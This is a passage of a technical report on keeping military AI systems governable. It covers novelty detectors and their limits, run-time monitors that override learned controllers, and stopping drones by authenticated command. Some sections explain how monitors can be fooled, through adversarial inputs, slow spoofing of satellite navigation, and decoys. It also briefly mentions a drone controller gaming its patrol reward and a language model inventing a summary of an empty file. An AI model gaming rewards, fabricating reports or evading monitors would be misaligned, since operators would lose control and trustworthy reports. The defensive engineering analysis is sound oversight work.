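| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 64.0% | 92.3% | 34.4% |
| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60.4% | 93.8% | 29.5% |

VarRatio, which had the best average of the 11 detectors compared, missed 42% of novel images when averaged over all five sets. Even a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still miss nearly a third of novel images at a working threshold.

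Detectors can do much better if their designers tune them on examples of the novelty they will face, but Lee and Kang found that most of this gain disappears when the detector faces novelty it wasn't tuned on. When they fitted a detector to half of a set of novel images and tested it on the other half, it missed 5%. When they fitted it to other sets and tested it on a new one, it missed 35%. The detector had learned mainly to recognize a particular set of images, not novelty in general. A supplier who obtains samples of a government's test anomalies could therefore honestly report an excellent result for a detector that would fail in the field.

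Results depend heavily on the images, too. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, grades novelty as near, far or extreme. A method called Gram reached AUROCs of 88%, 94% and almost 100% on the three grades. In OpenOOD v1.5, Gram had scored 62% on the near sets for ImageNet and 80% on the far ones, worse than the confidence baseline. A program office therefore can't expect a published ranking of detectors to hold for its own camera.

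### Aerial and radar images

There is less published evidence on the kinds of images that military systems use. A 2025 review, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, found that the problem had received relatively little attention in remote sensing. In the largest relevant test, *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), Xiang, Xu and colleagues assembled 157,674 satellite, drone and infrared images in 189 categories and trained detectors on satellite photographs. Average performance fell by 20% to 30% when the test images showed familiar kinds of object at a different angle, height or resolution, and by 30% to 40% when the images came from a different type of sensor. The detectors often flagged familiar objects as novel, which on a drone would cause repeated false alarms whenever it changed altitude.

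Weather is a similar problem. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) provides simulated aerial images in different weather conditions, so researchers can change the weather while keeping everything else the same. This is useful for the truck-finding drone, although simulated snow may differ from real snow in ways that affect a classifier.

Most public work on recognizing military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The standard dataset, MSTAR, dates from the late 1990s, and classifiers have scored close to 99% on its standard test for years. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) explains that this figure is misleading because the training and test images share the same backgrounds. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background, one classifier's accuracy fell from 98%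 to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it reached with the vehicle hidden.

If a classifier recognizes vehicles partly by the ground around them, a novelty detector that uses its features would probably have the same fault. It could accept an unknown vehicle parked on familiar ground and flag a familiar vehicle on new ground, which is the opposite of what a commander needs.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory works on the unknown-vehicle problem under the name "confuser rejection". In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) combined many models into a system designed to reject vehicles outside its list. They trained the models on simulated radar images because real images are expensive to collect. The threshold for rejection is still a matter of judgment. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD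 Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), the user chooses it for each class of vehicle.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector far better than any of these would raise mostly false alarms if anomalies were rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies but also raises false alarms on 1% of normal frames. In a million frames, it would catch 99 of the 100 anomalies and raise 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal frames. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms would be real.

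In general, if p is the share of frames that are anomalous, r the share of anomalies caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. On average across its benchmark, VarRatio caught 58% of novelties at a 5% false-alarm rate. Those rates would produce 58 real alarms and 49,995 false ones here, so about one alarm in 860 would be real. How guards or pilots respond to such odds is a separate problem, but few people would keep checking alarms that are so rarely real.

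The contract for the depot's patrol drone sets a much stricter standard, allowing one false alarm per 20 flight hours. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 2.16 million frames in that time, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about 21,600 false alarms.

Designers can narrow the gap by requiring several alarms in a row. Three consecutive false alarms at 1% each would occur only once in a million tries if errors were independent, but errors in video rarely are. An odd-looking bush that sets off the detector in one frame will probably set it off in the next thirty. Accumulating evidence, as CUSUM does, removes random noise but not persistent errors like this one.

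The same arithmetic can make a detector look better in testing than it will in service. If testers stage an anomaly in half of their trials, 99% of this detector's alarms will be real, but only because anomalies are more common in the test. Hendrycks and Gimpel similarly considered AUROC a poor measure when one kind of input is far more common than the other. A useful test report therefore gives the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, along with an estimate of how common anomalies will be in service.

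### What normal data cannot teach

Better engineering might improve all these numbers, but there is a mathematical limit on what a detector can learn from normal examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set it out in an extended version of a 2022 conference paper. Their definition of success is demanding but natural. A learning method receives n normal examples and produces a rule that accepts or rejects inputs. The rule's risk is its average error over normal and novel inputs together:

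R = (1 − α)R_in + αR_out

where α is the share of inputs that are novel, R_in is the average error on normal inputs and R_out is the average error on novel ones. Detection is learnable if, as n grows, the method's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule, at a rate that holds for every combination of normal and novel inputs under consideration.

If every combination of normal and novel inputs is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the available rules all accept and reject the same inputs. The problem is overlap, when the same input could be either normal or novel. Suppose 10% of normal frames show a truck under a tarpaulin, and half of all frames in service are novel. In one valley, the novel frames show only cows, while in another they show only enemy decoys under identical tarpaulins. The training frames are the same for both valleys, so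 the method cannot use them to determine which valley it is in.

A rule that accepts tarpaulins makes no errors in the first valley, but in the second it lets through every decoy, for a total error of 50%. A rule that rejects them has a 5% error in either valley, which is the lowest possible in the second but avoidable in the first. Whichever rule the method learns will therefore have a higher error than necessary in one of the valleys, even with a million more training frames.

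Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input is both normal and novel, under conditions that ordinary neural networks usually meet. One exception is when the number of possible inputs is finite and the available rules include almost every conceivable one. Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many that this exception is of little practical help.

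They also found a more useful condition for cases where only finitely many distributions of normal data are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the best result on both the normal data and every kind of novelty that might accompany it. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirmed that it is not enough for normal and novel inputs not to overlap, even under a weaker definition of learnability that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. But a method can learn to detect novelty if every novel input is at least some fixed distance from every normal one. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of limited size, engineers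 can say in advance how many examples they need, a guarantee that a contract could use.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but not detectors that work on a stated class of anomalies. The patrol drone's contract lists fog, snow, darkness and wind, so its engineers can collect examples of each. They could use a light meter to detect darkness and an anemometer to detect wind, and train the recognition software with extra classes for fog and snow.

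This approach does not generalize far beyond the list. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "something else" class. The classifier correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

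### Strange inputs and unintended actions

A detector that recognized every novel input would still not detect unintended behavior, because a system can misjudge a familiar scene and handle a strange one well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier mislabeled about 5% of its test images, though none was anomalous and all came from the same source as its training images. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 80%.

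Li and colleagues argue that the standard methods do not measure what their users want to detect. Confidence scores measure how strongly a model favors one known label over the others. An ordinary photograph that contains both a dog and a ball can therefore receive a low score, and the team found that confidence scores barely separated such photographs from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 60%.

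Distance scores measure whether an image produces unusual features, but a model learns only the features that help it tell its training classes apart. The team trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance, because the training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats.

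Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Even using features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, a classifier given examples of both normal and novel images had an error of more than 5% in separating them. Any detector that relied on those features would face the same limit.

The detector can also raise an alarm when the model is working properly. If the truck-finder still recognizes trucks correctly in light snow, an alarm about the snow interrupts a useful search. Training a model to be unsure about strange inputs can make it handle them worse. When Li and colleagues trained a small image model this way, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. This trade-off makes the 2020 principle even harder to reconcile with the White House's 2026 definition of robustness.

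Some researchers try to predict errors directly by estimating how accurate a model will be on new, unlabeled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 test collections. The methods worked for some changes in the data, such as artificial blur and noise, but not reliably for more complex real-world changes. Even a good estimate of average accuracy would not identify which report was wrong.

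Anomaly detectors can also miss unintended actions. The patrol drone that earns points by swinging its camera between two stretches of fence receives ordinary images. A detector of unusual movements might catch the swinging, as long as its examples of normal flight came from patrols done as intended. If they came from the trained controller itself, the detector would treat the swinging as normal. Likewise, a language model that makes up a summary of an empty file produces an ordinary-looking summary. Anomaly detection gives much stronger evidence about whether a system has left its operating domain than about whether it is doing what people intended.

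### Inputs designed to look normal

Everything so far assumes that anomalies arise by accident, but an enemy can choose them. An attacker with access to the detector can adjust an image step by step until its anomaly score falls below the threshold. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* describes an early test in which the researchers generated meaningless images by minimizing their Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. They reported that their detector withstood the attack, and noted that an attacker would need the detector's class averages and covariance, which are hard to compute without the training data.

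This evidence is encouraging but limited. The designers attacked their own detector, and only on one network trained on small pictures. Their failure to find a successful attack does not show that none exists. Secrecy also helps less once an enemy captures a drone and can extract its software.

Attackers need no mathematics to exploit the overlap at the center of Fang and colleagues' theorem. A decoy built to resemble a listed vehicle produces a normal image. Conformal prediction does not prevent this, because its guarantee covers only false alarms on normal frames and does not limit how many decoys get through.

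Sequential detectors can be slow to catch an attack that shifts the readings only slightly. Suppose a drone compares its satellite-navigation position with an estimate from its motion sensors, and CUSUM monitors the difference using the 11.7 threshold from the earlier table. False satellite signals that shift each reading by one standard deviation trigger the alarm in about 2.4 seconds. If the attacker shifts the readings by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the average delay rises to about 21 minutes, by which time the patrol may be over. Lowering the allowance k would catch the smaller shift sooner but cause more false alarms.

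An enemy can also set off alarms on purpose. Balloons, smoke or painted tarpaulins could trigger a detector again and again at little cost, until its owners raised the threshold or switched it off. The most dependable defense is probably a second sensor that works on a different principle. A plywood truck can fool a camera, but to fool an infrared sensor as well, it needs a heat source where the engine should be.

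## Automatic disengagement by run-time monitors

For some hazards, such as leaving a corridor or hitting the ground, engineers can do much better than an anomaly detector. Onboard sensors can measure the relevant position, speed or height, and the laws of motion determine how late a drone can still stop. Run-time assurance is a design in which a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller before the vehicle breaks a limit on one of these quantities. For these hazards, it can meet the governable principle's requirement to avoid unintended consequences. It also provides automatic disengagement, since the controller loses command while the vehicle keeps running.

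### How a monitor overrides a controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) divides the design into a primary controller, a backup controller, a monitor and decision logic. On the depot's patrol drone, the primary controller would be the neural network that flies the patrol, which nobody has proved safe. The backup controller would be a short program that can only brake to a hover. The monitor predicts where the network's next command would take the drone and checks whether the backup could still keep the drone within its limits from there. If it could, the decision logic passes the command to the motors; otherwise, it switches to the backup.

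The drone repeats this cycle many times a second. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in slightly simpler notation is:

u_act = u_des if F(x, u_des) is in C_S, and u_b otherwise

Here x is the drone's state (its position and velocity). The network proposes the command u_des, the backup proposes u_b, and u_act is the command that reaches the motors. F(x, u_des) is the predicted state one step later. C_S is the safe set, the states from which the backup can keep the drone within its limits indefinitely.

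Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described it in 1995 for industrial computers that had to stay dependable while their software changed.

The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control to the network. An "unlatched" design returns it as soon as the danger has passed, so if the network keeps steering outward, the drone may switch rapidly between the network and the backup and wear out its motors. A "latched" design leaves the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as an operator's approval. Latching seems closer to what the governable principle requires, because an unlatched monitor soon returns the drone to the controller that just misbehaved.

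### How early the monitor has to act

A vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, too close for its brakes to prevent a crash. A monitor that waited until a vehicle reached its limits would therefore act too late.

Suppose the patrol drone flies at 20 meters per second straight toward the edge of its corridor. If the monitor and motors take half a second to respond, the drone covers 10 meters before it begins to slow. Braking at 4 meters per second squared then takes another 50 meters. With v for speed, τ for the delay and a for the braking rate, the stopping distance is

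vτ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 meters

The monitor must therefore act at least 60 meters inside the boundary. At the normal patrol speed of 10 meters per second, 17.5 meters would be enough. The corridor extends 100 meters from the fence, so a drone leaving the fence at 20 meters per second could fly straight outward for only 40 meters before the backup took over.

The result depends on an accurate braking rate. If a tailwind reduced it to 3 meters per second squared, the drone would need about 77 meters and would stop 17 meters outside its corridor. Designers usually add a buffer for such errors, which leaves the primary controller less room.

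Most vehicles are too complicated for a formula this short. The monitor can instead simulate the backup maneuver from the predicted state. It checks that the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a condition that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as a hover for a quadcopter or a loiter circle for an airplane. Longer simulations can let the primary controller operate in more states, but their errors grow.

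### Braking gradually

A Simplex drone can fly at full speed until it is 60 meters from the boundary, and then it brakes as hard as it can. Control barrier functions allow a gentler response. Engineers first model the vehicle's motion as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, f(x) is the change that would happen without any command, and g(x) determines how much a command u adds. They then choose a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

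L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes. L_f h(x) is the part due to the vehicle's existing motion, and L_g h(x)u is the part due to the command. Engineers choose the function α, which must increase with h and equal zero when h is zero. Deep inside the safe set, α(h(x)) is large, so h can fall quickly. At the edge, α(h(x)) is zero, so h cannot fall and the vehicle cannot cross the edge. The filter normally picks the command closest to the primary controller's proposal among those that satisfy the inequality.

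For the patrol drone, let d be the distance to the boundary, v the speed toward it and u the acceleration toward it. Leaving out the delay to keep the arithmetic short, the distance to spare after braking is h = d − v²/(2a). Then L_f h is −v and L_g h is −v/a. If the engineers choose α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, the inequality becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table shows the result at 20 meters per second, with a = 4 and γ = 0.5 per second.

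| Distance to boundary | Distance to spare, h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 130 meters | 80 meters | Acceleration of up to 4 m/s² |
| 90 meters | 40 meters | Constant speed or braking |
| 70 meters | 20 meters | Braking at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 50 meters | 0 meters | Braking at the full 4 m/s² |

A suitable h is hard to find. If the engineers used the distance to the boundary, h = d, the commanded acceleration would not appear in the inequality, because acceleration changes the drone's speed at once but its position only later. The filter would then have no way to choose a command. Hobbs and colleagues consider finding a large enough safe set the key challenge in using this method.

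### Why the learned controller needs no proof

If the drone starts inside the safe set, it never leaves, whatever commands the network outputs. At every step, either the network's command passes the check, so the next state is also in the safe set, or the backup takes over and keeps the drone there. This proof doesn't depend on any facts about the network, so it holds even for a network that has learned to exploit its reward, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

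Testing alone could hardly give the same assurance. In commercial aviation, an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, and a thousand drones flying without a break would take 114 years to log a billion hours. A braking rule with two variables, however, is simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically.

The proof still assumes that the model of the drone's motion is accurate enough, the sensors report its true position, and the monitor finishes its calculation in time. Run-time assurance also adds components that can fail and gives attackers more to target, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job. They also do not intend it to replace all confidence in the primary controller. A drone whose monitor overrode that controller every few seconds might stay in its corridor but would be useless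 as a guard.

The standards organization ASTM International has turned the design into a standard, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) covered only unmanned aircraft and described how an applicant could give a civil aviation authority evidence that the design kept an aircraft acceptably safe. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft in general and presents run-time assurance as "an alternative to design-time assurance". This approach can be used with commercial software that was not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The monitor, backup and other assurance components must still meet the "design assurance level" that a safety assessment dictates.

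The 2017 version of the standard followed the Simplex design, while the revision allowed other filters. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, whose team included employees of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explained the reasons for the revision. A defense program office could cite the standard in a contract for the requirement that the patrol drone turn back before leaving its corridor, but the designers would still have to determine the safe boundary for that drone.

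### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has had a run-time monitor in service since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents F-16 pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that it uses a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity to identify an imminent crash. The software projects the recovery path. If that path would meet the terrain, including a safety buffer, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The pilot is the primary controller, with the recovery maneuver as a backup.

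In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science describes two more rescues of unconscious F-16 pilots, both over Nevada in 2020.

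The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Neither page is dated, so the current total may be higher. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Photographs from May in Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) show crews still maintaining it.

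Its designers worried as much about unnecessary activations as about missed ones. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third.

In a 1995 study to decide how late the system should act, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Researchers measured the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds and classed any activation with less time left as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

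Pilots can also choose a smaller safety buffer for low-level flying, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refueling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Auto GCAS thus combines the "human or automated" stops of the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft, since the software can override the pilot, who can also override it if conscious.

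This is strong evidence that a monitor can work in combat aircraft without annoying its users too much. However, pilots rarely fly at the ground, whereas a network might push against a limit on every flight if its training rewarded flying close to that limit. The monitor would then have to intervene far more often, and any error in its model would matter more.

### Tests with learned flight controllers

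The main American test aircraft for AI pilots is the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified F-16 that software can fly. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a team that trained a new type of neural network for live autonomous flight in six months. VISTA's most recent flights had supported Air Combat Evolution, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which training could take years. Testing on VISTA did not yet include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force plans to continue testing with operationally configured F-16s in a program called VENOM.

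Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a barrier-function filter on the same aircraft during five flights in September 2024. Their filter blends the pilot's command with a backup turn:

u_act = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b

The weight λ is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. The pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet, descend below 18,700 feet, cross a virtual fence and pull more than 4 g.

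The filter completed all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and did not cross the fence, but it exceeded the g-limit by fractions of a g because the engineers had used a simplified model of its actuators. It also bobbed when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. The team could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, which is turning such filters into products.

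A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. The mathematical argument applies equally to a pilot and a network, but a network's commands might expose errors in the aircraft model that a pilot's would not. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a learned controller with a barrier-function filter, but only in simulation, using a detailed model of the X-62A. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) used small drones to demonstrate learned controllers for inspecting spacecraft, with a monitor enforcing limits on position and velocity. None of these tests combined a learned controller with a barrier-function filter on a full-size aircraft in flight.

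### Mistakes that have no boundary

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the limits its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most run-time filters protect the vehicle, for example from collisions, without checking whether it can still complete its mission. If the patrol drone hovered over the same 200 meters of fence all day, a corridor monitor would not intervene.

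Mistaken identification is harder to prevent than crossing a boundary. To stop an armed drone from attacking a school bus that its software has labeled a truck, engineers would need a function h(x) that measured how close the drone was to making a mistake. They can calculate the distance to a boundary from position data, but the drone's state contains only the label "truck", not the vehicle's true identity. The classifier's confidence cannot substitute for that identity, because classifiers are often confident when they are wrong.

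There may be no safe fallback either. Holding fire usually does little harm, but it could be disastrous if the drone is defending troops under attack. If the truck-finding drone withholds a doubtful report, a convoy may drive into an ambush.

Engineers can limit the damage from a mistake by restricting where, when and how often a weapon may fire. A monitor can enforce those limits reliably, but it would still allow an attack on a bus inside the permitted area. Engineers could also have an anomaly detector trigger the backup, but even if the backup were proven safe, the drone would switch to it only when the detector recognized the problem.

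False satellite-navigation signals can defeat a monitor even when the hazard has a clear boundary, because the monitor measures the distance to that boundary from the wrong position. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for missing or implausible data, but an attacker who shifts the measured position slowly enough could pass them.

### When stopping creates a hazard

A fallback that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another, as the US Navy found with its drone boats in 2025. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* recounts a Wall Street Journal report, *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), on an exercise that May in which the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at 9 a.m.

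The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled and that they ran Anduril's Lattice software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. These accounts do not establish why the boats rejected their inputs. The automatic idling looks like a fallback that worked as designed, but in a place where it was not safe.

In a separate test off California that July, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit it, shot over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed while the first drifted.

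Idling may be a good fallback for a boat alone on open water, but a boat that idles in a group becomes an obstacle. To show that stopping is safe in a group, engineers would have to include the positions and speeds of nearby vessels in the state x and require each boat to keep enough distance to avoid one that stops ahead.

A rule for keeping a minimum distance can itself cause an accident. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes a June 2025 test in which a support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea. An operator on the dock accidentally disabled the lock that kept the boat's autonomy software off. The software required the boat to stay 80 meters from all other objects, including the vessel towing it. The boat sped away while still attached, swerved and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain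 into the water. Another crew rescued the captain, who was not seriously injured.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an interlock monitor for such cases, which blocks a maneuver while a robot is physically attached to something else. Auto GCAS has a similar rule for aerial refueling. After the accident, the drone boats got a prominent display of their operating mode and a physical button to block accidental commands.

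Sandboxx (2026) reported that the Navy later used the same type of boat, running Lattice, as a one-way attack craft against a retired warship in the 2026 RIMPAC exercise. If an armed boat like this idled after a fault, it would leave live explosives adrift, so its fallback would also have to make the warhead safe.

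## Deactivation by command

A run-time monitor would not stop a drone from attacking a school bus inside its permitted area, so the main remaining safeguard is a person who notices the mistake and orders the drone to stop. The order has to reach the drone, and the drone has to accept it and then end up somewhere acceptably harmless.

### Five kinds of stop

| Kind of stop | What an armed drone does | Word in the principle |
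|---|---|---|
| Breaking off | Abandons its attack and loiters, ready for another task | Disengage |
| Recall | Abandons its attack and flies home | Disengage |
| Shutting off one function | Keeps flying but can no longer release its weapon | Deactivate |
| Full shutdown | Lands and switches off, or falls if it is still in the air | Deactivate |
| Destruction | Blows itself up, or somebody shoots it down | Doubtful |

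The governable principle requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system, so a drone that could only be shut down completely would comply, even though cutting its motors in flight is often the most dangerous option short of destroying it. It would be better for contracts to require several kinds of stop, including reversible ones, which operators will probably hesitate less to use. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent to a recall is canceling the orders it has already sent, which works only if the systems that received them allow it.

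Destroying a drone is a poor fit for the principle's wording. A built-in explosive charge does deactivate a drone, if crudely, but the principle describes an ability that the Department will "design and engineer" into its AI, and shooting down a runaway drone requires no such ability. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) mentions that the Air Force had to take down one of its own MQ-9 Reapers in Afghanistan in September 2009, which ended the flight but doesn't show that the Reaper was governable.

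Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also requires the controls of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to provide "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating system functions. It does not specify how fast or from how far away those procedures must work.

### From the decision to a safe state

Stopping a drone by command takes five steps: someone decides to stop it, a transmitter sends the command, the drone checks that the command is genuine, its software carries out the command, and the drone reaches a safe state. If each step worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only about 95% of the time (0.99⁵).

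The check, called authentication, prevents anyone with a suitable transmitter from stopping the drone. In a common design, the drone and its ground station share a secret key K. The ground station numbers each command and computes a short tag:

tag = MAC(K, n, command)

Here n is the command's number and MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can practically predict without the key. The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if the tags match and n is higher than the number of the last command it accepted, so an enemy who records a genuine stop order cannot replay it later. Authentication takes little time, but it adds a way for a stop order to fail, since the drone will reject commands from a ground station loaded with an outdated key.

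The table gives an illustrative time budget for the depot's patrol drone, flying at 10 meters per second and braking at 4 meters per second squared. The satellite column assumes a relay about 36,000 kilometers up, so each signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and down, plus processing time.

| Step | Local radio | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
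| Operator decides and presses stop | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Command reaches the drone | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| Drone authenticates the command | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Software breaks off the patrol | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Drone brakes to a hover | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| **Total** | **6.0 s** | **7.1 s** |

The drone would travel about 48 meters before hovering in the first case and 59 in the second. The sample contract gave it two seconds to break off and loiter after the operator's command. Since braking to a hover takes 2.5 seconds, the drone can meet that requirement only if the two seconds end when braking starts. A contract therefore has to define when the measurement starts and ends.

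An attack leaves much less time to intervene. An armed drone diving at 40 meters per second covers 140 meters in the 3.5 seconds before a command sent by local radio takes effect. If the school bus first becomes recognizable 120 meters before impact, the command takes effect too late even over a perfect link.

### Jamming, distance and radio silence

Jamming often weakens a link before cutting it. Suppose the ground station repeats the stop command ten times a second, and jamming destroys a share q of the messages at random. The chance that at least one of n messages gets through is 1 − qⁿ. To reach 99%, the station needs 7 messages, or 0.7 seconds, if half of them are lost. It needs 4.4 seconds if 90% are lost and 46 seconds if 99% are lost. A real jammer may instead block every message for a minute, and repetition doesn't help during that time.

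The horizon limits a deactivation command sent over a long distance more than the signal's travel time does. Over flat ground, a radio link reaches about 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. A ground station with a 10-meter mast can reach a drone flying at 100 meters from about 54 kilometers away. If that drone dives on a target 45 kilometers away, it drops below the horizon about 60 meters above the ground. Hills and buildings would cut the link sooner, so a drone is most likely to be out of reach in the last moments of an attack.

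A drone keeping radio silence can still receive a stop order. But because it transmits nothing, the operator can't see what it is doing when deciding whether to send the order, and gets no confirmation afterward. Sending the order may also reveal the ground station's position. Underwater vehicles are even harder to reach, because radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. A vehicle that surfaced to listen every six hours would receive a stop order three hours late on average.

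### What to do when the link fails

Because a deactivation command may never arrive, designers have to decide in advance what the machine will do without it. The patrol drone's contract defines a lost link as five seconds without a valid signal. A shorter limit would interrupt patrols whenever the drone passed behind a building, while a longer one would leave it unsupervised for more time.

| Preset action | Benefit | Cost |
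|---|---|---|
| Continue | Jamming does not end the mission | Nobody can correct or cancel it |
| Hold | The link may recover, and operators know where to look | The drone burns fuel and becomes an easy target or an obstacle |
| Return | The owner usually gets the drone back | Jamming defeats the mission, and the route may lead an enemy to the base |
| Terminate | Unintended behavior ends for certain | The owner loses the drone, and the wreck may hurt people or reach the enemy |

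Every choice except continuing gives a jammer some control over the drone. An enemy who knows that the drone returns when its link fails can send it back by jamming the link. Designers can reduce the drawbacks by combining actions. The patrol drone might hover for 30 seconds and then fly back to its pad, while an armed drone might continue along its route with its weapon switched off.

The preset action can also fail. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing the MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the helicopter should have followed a preprogrammed route over part of the base. FlightGlobal reports that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after takeoff. The software should then have brought the helicopter straight back to land, but a Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's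 *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said that this "did not happen as planned."

Instead, the Fire Scout flew 23 miles to the north-northwest at 2,000 feet, entered Washington's restricted airspace and came within 40 miles of the city, according to Security Magazine. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), citing CNN, reports that it was out of control for about 20 minutes, or 200 times the six seconds in the local-radio budget. The onboard fallback had failed, but the operator regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly and grounded all six of its Fire Scouts. A tester could have looked for the fault by deliberately cutting the link.

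### The directive on lost links, time and area

The 2012 version of DoDD 3000.09 required designers to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version dropped that explicit rule and mentions "communications degradation" and jamming only in a list of possible causes of failure.

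The deletion probably changed less than it seems to. A semi-autonomous weapon may still engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not its link works. If a drone began to choose its own targets after losing its link, it would have an autonomous mode, and most weapons with such a mode need senior review. But testers must now infer what to check, which the old sentence specified exactly.

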